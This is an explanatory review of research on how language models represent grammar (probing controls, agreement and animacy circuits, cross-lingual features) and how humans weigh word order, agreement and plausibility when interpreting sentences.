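Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built such tasks for probes that label words with their parts of speech. They gave each distinct word one of 45 labels at random, and the word kept that label in every sentence. If "dog" happened to get the label for a past-tense verb, the probe had to call every "dog" a past-tense verb. No model can have learned these labels from text, so a probe should succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two scores the probe's selectivity:

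selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

The table shows the results for three probes on the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real labels. But the large network also learned 92.8% of the random labels, so it could have reached most of its 97.3% by memorising each word's usual part of speech. The linear probe's 97.2% is better evidence about ELMo, although it also memorised a great deal.

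Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was more accurate at predicting parts of speech on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 compared with 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from making individual words easier to recognise rather than from representing parts of speech better.

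One network was 92.3% accurate at finding which word each word depends on grammatically. It did slightly better, at 93.0%, on a meaningless control task in which each distinct word had a random rule, such as always attaching to the first word of the sentence.

Other researchers have questioned how to build the controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in a control task, so the control doesn't resemble natural language and favours memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe made from a prompt scored 74.48% on random labels, although other tests suggested that it was learning little by itself. Its explanation is that the representations can still help with random labels, because a state that clearly identifies a word makes that word's label easier to learn. *Information-Theoretic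 Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the amount of information needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the states, which removes the need to adjust the probe until it is selective.

Researchers still use controls, and they design them around the shortcuts a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states from a model's written reasoning, where a state's position partly predicts the label, so one of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A probe for grammatical roles could rely on each noun's usual role, so Papadimitriou and colleagues tested nouns in unusual roles.

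### Do better probe scores go with better grammar?

If a probe measures grammatical knowledge that models use, models with higher probe scores should do better on tests of grammar. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared probe scores with grammar test results in 32 open models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe, including Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, to recover parse trees from each model's hidden states. Before training the probes, they subtracted each word's embedding from its hidden state to reduce the influence of the word's own meaning.

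They took the grammatical tests from BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". Agarwal and colleagues applied the probe from each model's best layer to the acceptable sentences, and then fitted a straight line across the models:

accuracy on pairs = *a* + *b* × share of grammatical links that the probe recovers

For the structural probe, the slope *b* was 0.133, so a model whose probe score was 10 points higher tended to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The trend was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12), and differences in probe score explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy. A probe that predicts which word each word depends on gave a slope of zero.

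The evidence doesn't quite support the conclusion that probing "does not at all predict" grammatical performance, because the data are compatible with either no relation or a moderate one. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with only 32 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.35 to be statistically significant.

Results for individual grammatical phenomena were no stronger. Only pairs like "themselves" and "herself" showed a reliable relation, and only for two of the three probes. The researchers had also trained a control probe to predict how similarly two words are used in general, which is unrelated to sentence structure. This probe reliably predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, so an isolated correlation between a probe and a grammatical test can easily be a coincidence.

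Researchers made a more direct comparison using individual sentences. A model needs the link between a verb and its subject to choose between "is" and "are", so they checked whether the structural probe found this link in the pairs that the model got right. In three of the four difficult sets of pairs they used, only one of the two succeeded in 40–60% of cases for most models. This would happen about as often if the two results were unrelated. For example, if the probe finds the link in 70% of sentences and the model independently gets 60% of pairs right, only one of them succeeds 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 46%, of the time.

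These results show that a probe's accuracy is a poor predictor of what a model will do, at least for English and for models of this size. The models may still use sentence structure. They could use it in a form that these probes can't read, or they could fail on a pair because a frequent word outweighs the grammar. Agarwal and colleagues didn't change anything inside the models, so their experiment can't separate these explanations.

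They recommend tests of the output as the gold standard, but such tests need controls too. Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, re-examined an experiment on LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes one word at a time. The original experimenters had briefly trained each model on sentences with one structure, such as "The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers". Afterwards, its surprisal fell more for new sentences with that structure than for sentences with another. The experimenters took this as evidence that the model represented the structure.

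Kodner and Gupta got the same pattern for six of seven sentence types from a program that only counts sequences of up to four words, and again for six of seven when they scrambled the sentences used in the brief training. The effects were smaller than in the original test, but that test had set no minimum size. Word choice and local word order were enough to produce the pattern, so grammatical structure was not necessary.

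### What the published studies add up to

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) covers 337 articles on the grammatical knowledge of transformers, published up to July 2025, with 3,074 results in total. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering grammatical information. Of 140 that examined a model's internal components, 79% reported clear evidence of grammatical knowledge. Only 19% of the research used interventions. BERT and its variants accounted for 58% of the results, and 69% of the articles covered only English.

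Publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results more often than negative ones, could have raised both percentages. Suppose that 60 of 100 probing experiments succeed, and that researchers publish all of these but only a quarter of the other 40. The published success rate would be 60 out of 70, or 86%, so a figure near 85% is compatible with a much lower rate of success. Graichen and colleagues included preprints, which should reduce the bias, but excluded theses and blog posts, where failed experiments may be easier to find. They also relied on each article's own assessment of its evidence. Even allowing for publication bias, they conclude that transformers represent a substantial amount of grammar.

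The behavioural results are harder to attribute to this bias, because they show both what models do well and what they do badly. On BLiMP, the median model scored above 85% on every kind of agreement but below 75% on most phenomena that involve both grammar and meaning, including which nouns a verb can combine with and which noun "herself" can refer to. In a wider set of 1,557 scores from 113 languages, the difference was similar but less consistent, and models did better on pronouns and reflexives than on nested sentence structure.

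In studies of internal states, probes succeeded about as often on phenomena that models handle badly as on those they handle well. We would expect this if finding information with a probe is weak evidence that the model uses it. The result also matters for the question of integration, because "The onion chopped the chef" involves both grammar and meaning, and few studies have examined the internal mechanisms where the two meet.

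### Changing the subject's number

Subject-verb agreement is easier to study, because changing one noun from singular to plural changes the correct verb. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced how Gemma 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, chooses the verb form. In their English sentences, a clause such as "that embarrassed …" separates the subject ("executive" or "executives") from the position where the model must predict "has" or "have".

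In activation patching experiments, replacing the state at the subject noun in early layers changed the predicted verb. These experiments also showed that attention at layer 13 moved the subject's number to the last position, and that the seventh head in that layer had the largest effect. This head's outputs varied mainly along one direction, which separated singular from plural subjects.

A single unit in the same layer's feed-forward block then turned this signal into a preference for a verb form. When the subject was plural, the head's output made the unit's activation positive, which raised the scores of words such as "are" and "were". When the subject was singular, the activation became negative and raised the scores of "is", "has" and "was". The model used almost the same path for Spanish sentences.

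To test whether the model uses this direction, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found it with English sentences and then changed the head's output while the model processed Spanish ones:

new output = old output ± *α* × direction

The number *α* sets the size of the change. Adding the direction made plural verbs more likely than singular ones after singular Spanish subjects, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. In one example, the model's ten most likely next words included the singular forms "era" (was), "es" (is) and "fue" (was). After the change, the plural forms "son" (are) and "eran" (were) replaced them, while most of the other words stayed on the list. The change altered the verb's number and little else, which is strong evidence that the model uses the signal to choose the verb.

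The researchers found a similar head in two other Gemma models. Steering worked less well in Gemma 2 2B, where it weakened the preference for the correct Spanish verb with both singular and plural subjects but reversed it only with plural ones.

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) extended the question to 29 languages and five model families. They gave models a prompt of the form "Conjugation of the verb … in present tense:", followed by a pronoun. They then replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output for a different pronoun. In this way they mapped the heads that matter in each language, and they correlated the maps.

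Languages whose verbs change with the subject had similar maps, while languages without such changes had less similar ones. English resembled the first group mainly in the third person singular, the only place where its regular verbs change ("walks"). The main comparison used only the size of each head's effect, so two languages could look alike even if the same head pushed their predictions in opposite directions. The prompt also asked the model to conjugate a verb, and the researchers kept only cases in which it succeeded, so ordinary sentences might depend on other heads.

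Both experiments show a model using one cue, the subject's person or number. A model has to find the subject before it can use the subject's number, and word order probably helps with that. But neither experiment varied word order, so they don't show that the head combines word order with number.

### Features shared across languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied number, gender, tense and other grammatical properties in the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Aya 23. Using sentences in 23 languages, they trained a linear probe on the model's middle layer for each property and language. They then used sparse autoencoders, as Hanna and Mueller did for garden-path sentences, to find the 32 features that most influenced each probe. Up to half of these features were the same across languages,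 and one was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

Next they removed features and measured the probes again. In Llama 3, removing every feature shared by at least two languages lowered the probes' performance to 61% on average. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so a small set of features accounted for most of the probes' success.

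This intervention changes the probe's output, so it shows which features the probes depend on but leaves open whether the model depends on them. In a separate experiment on the model itself, the researchers fixed selected features at unusually high or low values while the model translated between languages including English, French, German and Turkish. They report that this changed tense, number or gender in the translations as intended, with few side effects on other properties. This is evidence that the model uses those features, again for one grammatical property at a time.

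Different properties also shared some features, 13.9% on average, but singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6%. Many languages mark these two with a single form, such as French "il", so the overlap may come from words that are both singular and masculine. Shared features don't show that the model combines the two properties to reach a result that depends on both.

### Predicting a person or a thing

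Animacy is more closely related to who did what, because living beings are more likely to be agents. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for the components that make a model expect a person or a thing. They used pairs of unfinished passive sentences such as "The victim was examined by the" and "The victim was blinded by the". The first is more likely to continue with a person, and the second with an inanimate cause such as a light.

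For each sentence, they subtracted the average score of more than 400 inanimate nouns from the average score of more than 400 nouns for people. A model succeeded on a pair if the result was positive for the verb that calls for a person and negative for the other verb. Guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4 billion) and Qwen 3 (4 billion) succeeded on 45–50% of pairs. The rest of the analysis covers only those successes, so it doesn't explain why the models so often failed.

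The researchers then ranked the connections between the model's components by their estimated effect on this preference. They processed the "blinded" sentence, but replaced what passed along the highest-ranked connections with the corresponding values from the "examined" sentence. They measured how much of the difference this restored:

faithfulness = (patched preference − "blinded" preference) / ("examined" preference − "blinded" preference)

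For example, if the preference for a person is −1 after "blinded" and 2 after "examined", and the patch raises the first value to 1.55, the faithfulness is 2.55 / 3, or 0.85. Qwen 3 reached this level with 1.74% of its connections, and the other models needed 7–13%. Randomly chosen connections restored almost nothing. Removing the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in all four models, while removing other groups of 20 reduced it much less.

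The researchers call such a set of connections a circuit. To see whether a circuit handles animacy in general, they tested it with different sentences, with proper names as the possible answers, and with both changes. The table shows the percentage each circuit got right by itself, with the whole model's score in brackets.

| Model | Different sentences | Names as answers | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
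| GPT-2 small | 95 (85) | 69 (100) | 5 (86) |
| Llama 3.2 | 91 (89) | 89 (100) | 17 (94) |
| Gemma 3 | 70 (92) | 83 (100) | 47 (84) |
| Qwen 3 | 33 (84) | 79 (100) | 52 (94) |

With both changes, the whole models still did well but the circuits mostly failed, so other parts of the models must contribute to this ability. The high scores in the first column may also overstate how well the circuits transfer. The different sentences came from BLiMP, in pairs like "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" and "Amanda was respected by some picture". If the right answer is always a person, a circuit that always favoured people would score well.

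Within the circuits, feed-forward blocks mattered more than attention heads. Verbs that call for a person were already separate from other verbs before the first layer, and the heads' attention weights were very similar for both sentences of a pair. The difference therefore starts with the verb, and later feed-forward blocks turn it into a preference for one kind of noun.

This experiment shows that the model uses one cue, the kind of agent a verb usually has. The expected noun also depends on the construction. After a passive verb, "by the" should be followed by an agent or a cause, whereas "The victim examined the" should be followed by something to examine. But all the sentences were passive, so the experiment can't show whether the model combines the two cues.

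The closest existing work may be a study of GPT-2 small by Li, Cong and Francis (2026), which Punzo and colleagues cite. It identified attention heads through which the animacy of the nouns affects whether the model produces an active or a passive sentence. But the study concerns how the model phrases a sentence, not how it interprets one.

Yamakoshi and colleagues intervened on pronouns, and Hanna and Mueller intervened on garden-path features, but these studies also didn't vary word order and general knowledge independently. The clearest case of two cues combining in one component is a BERT attention head whose weights followed the agent across constructions. Denning and colleagues, who studied this head, read its weights but didn't change them.

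### Are grammar and meaning separate?

If a model kept grammar and meaning entirely apart, the two could not combine in one representation. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) tested how far they can be separated in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and found similar results in two much smaller models.

To isolate grammar, they averaged the states of sentences that have the same sequence of word classes but different meanings, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars". To isolate meaning, they averaged the states of one sentence's translations into six languages. They then removed from a sentence's state *X* the part that lies along one of these averages, *S*:

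*X* − [(*X* · *S*) / |*S*|²] *S*

For example, if *X* is (3, 4) and *S* is (2, 0), the formula subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4). After each removal, they measured whether sentences with matching grammar or matching meaning were still closer to each other than to other sentences. The measure is 0 for unrelated sets and 1 if every sentence's nearest neighbour is the same in both sets.

Sentences with matching grammar had similar internal states at every layer, with similarity above 0.7 when the researchers kept the states of the last six tokens in order. Paraphrases had little similarity in the early layers and much more in the middle layers. Removing the average for meaning hardly affected the similarity between sentences with matching grammar, while removing the average for grammar had a stronger effect on the similarity between paraphrases. Acevedo and colleagues conclude that grammar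 and meaning are partly separate in the model and that the separation is uneven.

Part of the unevenness could come from the averages. The translations have different word orders, so little English grammar should remain in their average. The sentences with a shared sequence of word classes are all English, and if there are only a few of them, some of their meaning will remain in their average. Subtracting this average would then make paraphrases less similar even if the model kept grammar and meaning apart. Subtracting the average for the wrong grammatical pattern also had a strong effect in the middle layers when the researchers kept the tokens in order, and they did not settle on a reason.

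The experiment measures distances between the model's states, not how the model uses them. It also defines grammar as the sequence of word classes, which doesn't identify the agent. "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef" have the same grammar under this definition, and the difference in who did the chopping is treated as part of their meaning.

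## Do people and models weigh the cues in the same way?

Speakers of different languages weigh the cues differently. When English speakers hear "The pencil are kicking the cows", they usually say the pencil is doing the kicking, because it comes before the verb. Italian speakers who hear a sentence like this in Italian usually choose the cows, because the plural verb agrees with them. *Cue validity and sentence interpretation in English, German, and Italian* (MacWhinney, Bates and Kliegl, 1984) used such conflicts to measure how much each cue counts in each language. To judge whether a model weighs cues as people do, we first need to know what determines the weights in people.

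### Available and reliable cues

The 1984 experiment tested Elizabeth Bates and Brian MacWhinney's competition model, in which every cue has a strength and listeners choose the interpretation with the most support. People learn the strengths from experience, and a cue becomes strong if it is often available when a listener needs it and rarely misleads. The German article "der", for example, marks a masculine singular subject but has other uses. MacWhinney and colleagues estimate that it is available as a cue to the subject in about 25% of transitive clauses and reliable about 65% of the time. In later descriptions of the theory, a cue's validity is the product of these two numbers, here about 0.16.

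Reliability matters more than availability in the theory. In an earlier computer simulation of how children learn word forms, MacWhinney raised a cue's strength by 0.1 each time it was correct and lowered it by 0.2 each time it was misleading, though nobody had tested these values. With them, a cue that is right 65% of the time loses a little strength on average (0.65 × 0.1 − 0.35 × 0.2 = −0.005), however often it appears.

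The participants were 24 English speakers, 24 Italian speakers and 20 German speakers. Each heard 81 short sentences and said which of two nouns was doing the action. The sentences combined three word orders with three patterns each of agreement, animacy and stress. The researchers paired nouns and verbs at random, so participants heard sentences like "The eraser the pig chases". The table shows the percentage of the variation in people's choices that each cue explained, and stress by itself explained almost none of it.

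| Cue | English | Italian | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | 50.0 | 1.4 | no reliable effect |
| Agreement with the verb | 0.9 | 54.0 | 10.4 |
| Animacy | 1.0 | 4.2 | 20.2 |

English speakers followed word order even in orders that English hardly ever uses. In "Licks the cow the goat", they tended to choose the goat as the one licking. The cow comes directly after the verb, where English puts objects. German speakers chose the first noun about 62% of the time, whatever the order.

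The German column leaves out case marking, the strongest German cue. Articles in German can mark a noun as subject or object, and in a pilot study, speakers who heard clear case marking relied on it completely. The researchers therefore used only nouns whose subject and object forms are the same. The figures show which cues German speakers use without case marking, as in about 30% of transitive clauses in German writing. In *Processing of Morphological and Semantic Cues in Russian and German*, Kempe and MacWhinney later compared case marking with animacy by measuring how quickly people chose the matching picture. Case marking had a larger effect on reaction times in Russian, where it is more often available, than in German.

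The percentages also depend on which cues compete. Italian speakers relied most on animacy when agreement didn't show which noun was the subject. We would expect this if people multiply odds, as in the invented example in the first section, because a cue worth 3 to 1 moves a listener from 50% to 75% sure, but from 95% to only about 98%. The 1.0% for animacy in English doesn't mean that English speakers can't use the meanings of the nouns, since Mahowald and colleagues' participants usually found the subject from the words alone.

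By this theory, how much a language model relies on a cue should depend on how available and reliable that cue is in its training text. A model trained on Italian should rely on agreement, and one trained on Russian on case. Case endings did little to help the multilingual models in the earlier test on scrambled Russian, but that test measured how well they filled in missing words, not how they identify who did what.

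### Early guesses and shortcuts

A choice of noun made after the sentence has ended doesn't show when each cue took effect. Early theories of reading proposed simple structural rules, such as attaching new words to the phrase just read. Constraint-based theories hold that meaning, earlier text and general knowledge influence from the start which structure readers build, often before any word settles it. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) summarises the classic evidence for this view, which is that a supportive context can make sentences built like "The dog found in the park was covered in mud" much less difficult.

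According to Fernanda Ferreira's "good-enough" theory, readers often don't fully analyze a sentence. They build an interpretation that suits their task, partly by using shortcuts. *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* (Asami and Sugawara, 2024) describes two shortcuts that Ferreira proposed in 2003 to explain why people sometimes take "The professor bit the dog" to mean that the dog bit the professor. Readers may treat the first noun as the agent, or they may choose the more likely event.

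These shortcuts disagree about the professor and the dog, so a reader who uses them may still get the answer right. In "The dog was bitten by the man", both give the wrong answer, and only "was" and "by" show that the man did the biting. Implausible passives should therefore cause many errors, and *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* reports that people often misidentify the agent or the patient in them. Readers can be more careful when they need to be, and they seldom make such mistakes when proofreading, for example. On this theory, how much weight they give grammar therefore depends on the task.

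### Readers who allow for errors

An unlikely sentence may also be a likely sentence that somebody garbled. Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, proposed that readers take this into account. Their account is called the noisy-channel model, after a term from the theory of communication. It says that a reader who perceives one sentence estimates which sentence the writer intended:

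P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(intended) × P(perceived | intended)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is how likely anyone is to intend that sentence, given what the reader knows about language and the world. The second is how likely a mistake by the writer, printer or reader is to turn the intended sentence into the perceived one.

Taken literally, "The mother gave the candle the daughter" means that the candle received the daughter. Adding "to" gives the sensible "The mother gave the candle to the daughter". Suppose, with invented numbers, that writers intend the sensible message 200 times as often as the literal one, and that they drop a small word like "to" once in 100 times. The odds for the sensible reading are then 200 × 0.01, or 2 to 1. "The ball kicked the girl" needs two added words, "was" and "by", to become "The ball was kicked by the girl". If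 writers drop each word independently, the odds for the sensible reading are only 200 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.02, so the literal reading is 50 times as likely.

On this account, the strength of word order depends on how easily an error could have produced the order the reader sees. "The onion chopped the chef" is also two words away from a sensible passive, so people should mostly take it literally.

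Participants in the experiments read implausible sentences in ten constructions and answered questions such as "Did the daughter receive something/someone?" Their answers show which reading they chose. The lecture slides *Language processing over a noisy channel* (Gibson, 2016) include the following percentages of literal readings.

| Sentences | Literal readings |
|---|---|
| Two changes away from a sensible sentence | 93.4 |
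| One change away | 56.1 |
| One change away, if the writer added a word | 66.1 |
| One change away, if the writer dropped a word | 46.0 |
| One change away, when many other sentences contained errors | 42.7 |
| One change away, when more of the other sentences were implausible | 72.6 |

The third and fourth rows fit the idea that people drop words more easily than they add them. For the fifth row, the researchers put errors into 30 of the 60 filler sentences by adding, removing or transposing words. In the invented example, doubling the chance of a dropped word would raise the odds for the sensible reading of the mother and the candle from 2:1 to 4:1. For the last row, they raised the share of implausible sentences from 1 in 8 to 5 in 16, which should make readers less surprised by a candle that receives a daughter. Both changes moved the readings in the predicted direction, and they are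 the best evidence for the account because the sentences being interpreted stayed the same.

An experiment with accents also supports this. The same speaker recorded the sentences with and without a foreign accent, and listeners chose the sensible reading more often when they heard the accent. The effect was about 20% for sentences like the one about the candle. The accent made no significant difference to active and passive sentences such as "The ball kicked the girl", which need two changes to make sense.

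More recent work tests whether readers know which errors people tend to make. In "The gift for the children are under the bed", the writer may have meant one gift or several. *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics* separates the intended message *M*, the error *E* and the observed sentence *O*:

P(*M*, *E* | *O*) ∝ P(*O* | *E*, *M*) × P(*E* | *M*) × P(*M*)

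According to its title, readers' corrections closely match the errors that speakers and writers really make.

The account depends on what counts as one error. If writers easily swapped two nouns, "The onion chopped the chef" would be one error away from a sensible sentence, and readers should correct it often. The 93.4% rate of literal readings suggests readers consider such swaps unlikely. *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* also describes a disagreement about where the non-literal readings come from. Some researchers think people misinterpret the sentence while reading it, and others think people understand it correctly but go wrong when they answer the question.

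### When roles affect people's predictions

Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) focus on timing in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*. They tested three sizes of GPT-2, two of BERT and two of RoBERTa with sentences from earlier experiments on people, such as "The restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress served". Swapping the customer and the waitress makes "served" a strange verb, although the same words come before it.

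The earlier experiments measured the N400, an electrical brain response that is larger when the context has not led a person to expect a word. The response to "served" was about the same in both versions. When the researchers replaced one of the nouns, as in "which readers the author had hired" instead of "which illustrator the author had hired", the response changed at once. People's early predictions therefore depend on which participants the sentence mentions, and the participants' roles matter only later.

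For the models, Lee and colleagues measured the corresponding effect at the verb:

effect = surprisal in the implausible sentence − surprisal in the plausible sentence

A positive value means that the verb had higher surprisal for the model where it made less sense. The table compares the results with the early response in people.

| What changes | Example | Early response in people | Effect in the models |
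|---|---|---|---|
| The participants swap roles (120 pairs) | "which customer the waitress served", "which waitress the customer served" | no clear difference | smaller than for a replaced noun, and none in the small GPT-2 |
| One participant is replaced (120 pairs) | "which illustrator the author had hired", "which readers the author had hired" | clear difference | larger than for swapped roles |
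| The verb changes its form (96 pairs) | "The hearty meal was devoured", "The hearty meal was devouring" | no clear difference | by far the largest |

The small GPT-2 comes closest to people's early response in the first two rows. But people eventually notice that customers don't usually serve waitresses, and this model's prediction at the verb shows no sign of this. The larger models were better at telling plausible verbs from implausible ones, so they were less like the early response.

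Lee and colleagues see a difference in mechanism in the last row. People respond similarly to a swap of roles and a change of verb form, which suggests that they use one general representation of who does what. The models respond very differently to the two. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because the model scores the same verb in two contexts in the first two rows, but in the last row it scores "devoured" and "devouring", which are different words with different frequencies after "was". BERT and RoBERTa can also use what comes after the verb, and "devouring by the kids" is poor English regardless of the meal's role. The large effect could therefore come mostly from grammar and word choice, not roles.

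Probes on the verb's hidden state had the same problem. They separated "devoured" from "devouring" almost perfectly, but they could do this by detecting the ending alone. When the roles were swapped and the verb stayed the same, the probes were close to chance for the small GPT-2, reached about 70% for the medium GPT-2 and the large BERT, and reached 80–90% for the large RoBERTa. RoBERTa's score fell to about 70% in its last layers, so a test of its output alone would underestimate what the middle layers contain.

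Lee and colleagues also looked for the attention head that gave the most weight to the subject when the model processed the verb. In the small GPT-2, this head gave the subject an average weight of 0.53 and the object 0.18 in plausible sentences with swappable roles. In the large RoBERTa, the weights were 0.68 and 0.06. They conclude that the models probably identify which noun is the subject but have trouble using this to judge the verb. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because they chose each head for favouring the subject. Also, in "which customer the waitress served" the subject stands directly before the verb, so a head that always favoured the previous word would produce the same pattern.

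People also show a later response than the N400, called the P600, after some kinds of error. Gibson describes an experiment in which 24 people read sentences such as "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing" followed by different last words. "Hearse" produced only an N400, while "antidote", a likely slip for "anecdote", also produced a P600. Gibson and his colleagues propose that the P600 occurs when a reader corrects an error, and they list "The hearty meal was devouring" among the sentences that produce it. On this proposal, people do respond to the mismatch between the meal and its role, but with the later P600. Surprisal is a single number for each word, so it can't represent an earlier and a later response separately.

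### How long people take to read a word

Lee and colleagues cite work showing that, in ordinary text, surprisal correlates strongly with reading times and with the N400, and that the link with reading times holds across languages. Small versions of GPT-2 predict reading times better than large models do, even though the large models are better at predicting words and at other language tasks.

The match is poorer for sentences that readers tend to misread at first. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) reported that surprisal from neural models predicts the extra difficulty of such sentences but underestimates it. In a large benchmark, Huang and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that surprisal explains this difficulty.

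Underestimating means that readers slow down more than we would predict from the change in probability. As an invented example, suppose that each extra bit of surprisal slows a reader by 3 milliseconds in ordinary text, and that "was" in "The dog found in the park was covered in mud" has 5 bits more surprisal than in an unambiguous version. The predicted delay is then 15 milliseconds. If readers actually take 60 milliseconds longer, something other than surprisal must account for the remaining 45.

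One possible explanation is that people have to rebuild the sentence. A reader who has settled on the dog as the finder has to start again at "was", while a model that has kept both readings only has to shift its probabilities. This would fit Hanna and Mueller's evidence that Pythia keeps features of both readings active. However, we can't tell from reading times alone whether people rebuild the structure. They might also slow down to check for a misprint, as the noisy-channel account would predict.

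### Good-enough answers from BERT

If people often rely on shortcuts, a model that does the same might be making human-like errors. Asami and Sugawara built 7,680 items to test this, using eight constructions, including the active, the passive and several with a giver, a gift and a recipient. Half the sentences were implausible, such as "The ball kicked the boy" and "The boy gave the apple the girl". Some items had one or two extra clauses, which made them harder to remember.

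People read each sentence, pressed a key to make it disappear, and then answered a yes–no question such as "Did the boy kick the ball?" The 304 participants, all English speakers, answered 86.6% of the questions correctly, and accuracy fell from 92.8% with one clause to 80.9% with three. Plausibility hardly mattered, as accuracy was 87.9% on plausible sentences and 85.4% on implausible ones. Most errors were on questions whose correct answer was no, where people scored 76.5%, compared with 96.7% when the answer was yes. Asami and Sugawara think people often said yes because the question contained the same words as the sentence.

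Three people answered each item, and the researchers counted the majority answer as the human answer. This hides some individual mistakes. If each person is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

Asami and Sugawara fine-tuned 24 versions of BERT, with 2 to 12 layers and 2 to 12 attention heads, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested the models on the same items, presented as sentence pairs. The full BERT was right on 69.2% of items. The table compares its accuracy with the people's on the items whose correct answer was no.

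| Construction | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|
| Passives ("The boy was kicked by the ball") | 43.5 | 85.6 |
| Verbs with three participants ("The boy gave the apple the girl") | 7.0 | 66.0 |

BERT scored 83.3% on active sentences with two participants. It also scored 7.0% on a yes–no task, far below the 50% that guessing would give, so it was following a rule that gave the wrong answer. It usually judged two sentences with the same words to have the same meaning. People showed the same tendency, but less strongly.

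The main measure was how often a model's answers matched people's. The full BERT matched them on 74.3% of items, and Asami and Sugawara conclude that smaller models, several of which scored above 70%, can also learn good-enough processing. But a model that always answered yes would score about 60%, because people said yes on 96.7% of the items where that was right and on 23.5% of those where it was wrong. The full BERT scored 14 points higher than this, and the two-layer models, which averaged 58.7%, did no better than always answering yes.

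The results also depended heavily on the fine-tuning. BERT was right on only 53% of the items when it was fine-tuned without one of the three sets of training examples, the one designed to discourage such shortcuts. Adding 800 examples similar to the passives and three-participant sentences raised its match with people from 74.3% to 84.3%. This shows that the weakness on passives can't come entirely from the model's design, but it doesn't show that BERT learned a general rule, because the added examples closely resembled the test items. BERT's result without the extra examples is still a reason to be cautious about earlier findings on word order, most of which came from active sentences with two participants.

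### Which noun ran away from the reporters?

In these tests, one reading is plausible and the other is nearly impossible, since a ball can't kick. Karakaş used Turkish sentences in which both readings are possible but one is more likely. One example translates as "The bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters was very strong". In Turkish, the clause about running away comes before both nouns and can describe either one, but a model is more likely to run from reporters than a bodyguard is.

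The experiment had 40 such sentences. General knowledge favoured the noun that comes first in Turkish (the model in the example) in half of them and the other noun in the rest. Independent ratings confirmed the intended difference. Karakaş excluded people with unusually fast or slow responses, leaving 86 native speakers. Participants read each sentence and then answered a "who" question under time pressure.

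People chose the second noun 26.3% of the time when plausibility favoured the first, and 65.2% when it favoured the second, a shift of 38.9 percentage points. The odds of choosing the second noun rose from about 0.36 to about 1.87, a factor of 5.2. If plausibility is equally strong in both directions, it multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.3, and the odds without it would be 0.8. People therefore had only a slight preference for the first noun and relied mostly on general knowledge.

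For the models, Karakaş compared the average log-probability per token of two short continuations, each of which fits only one reading. If the continuation for the second noun scored higher, Karakaş counted the model as choosing that noun.

| | Second noun chosen when plausibility favoured the first | Second noun chosen when plausibility favoured the second | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26.3% | 65.2% | +38.9 |
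| Turkish GPT-2 | 30% (6 of 20) | 30% (6 of 20) | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters, adapted to Turkish | 50% (10 of 20) | 60% (12 of 20) | +10 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 90% (9 of 10) | 70% (7 of 10) | −20 |

With 10 or 20 sentences in each cell, these three shifts are very uncertain, and none is statistically different from zero. A rough 95% interval for the DeepSeek model runs from about −21 to +41 points, which includes the human figure. The intervals for the other two models do not include it, so there is some evidence that they respond less to plausibility than people do. The paper's subtitle, "Humans Succeed, Large Language Models Do not", is stronger than this evidence supports, but Karakaş limits the conclusion to the models tested, which don't include the strongest systems for Turkish.

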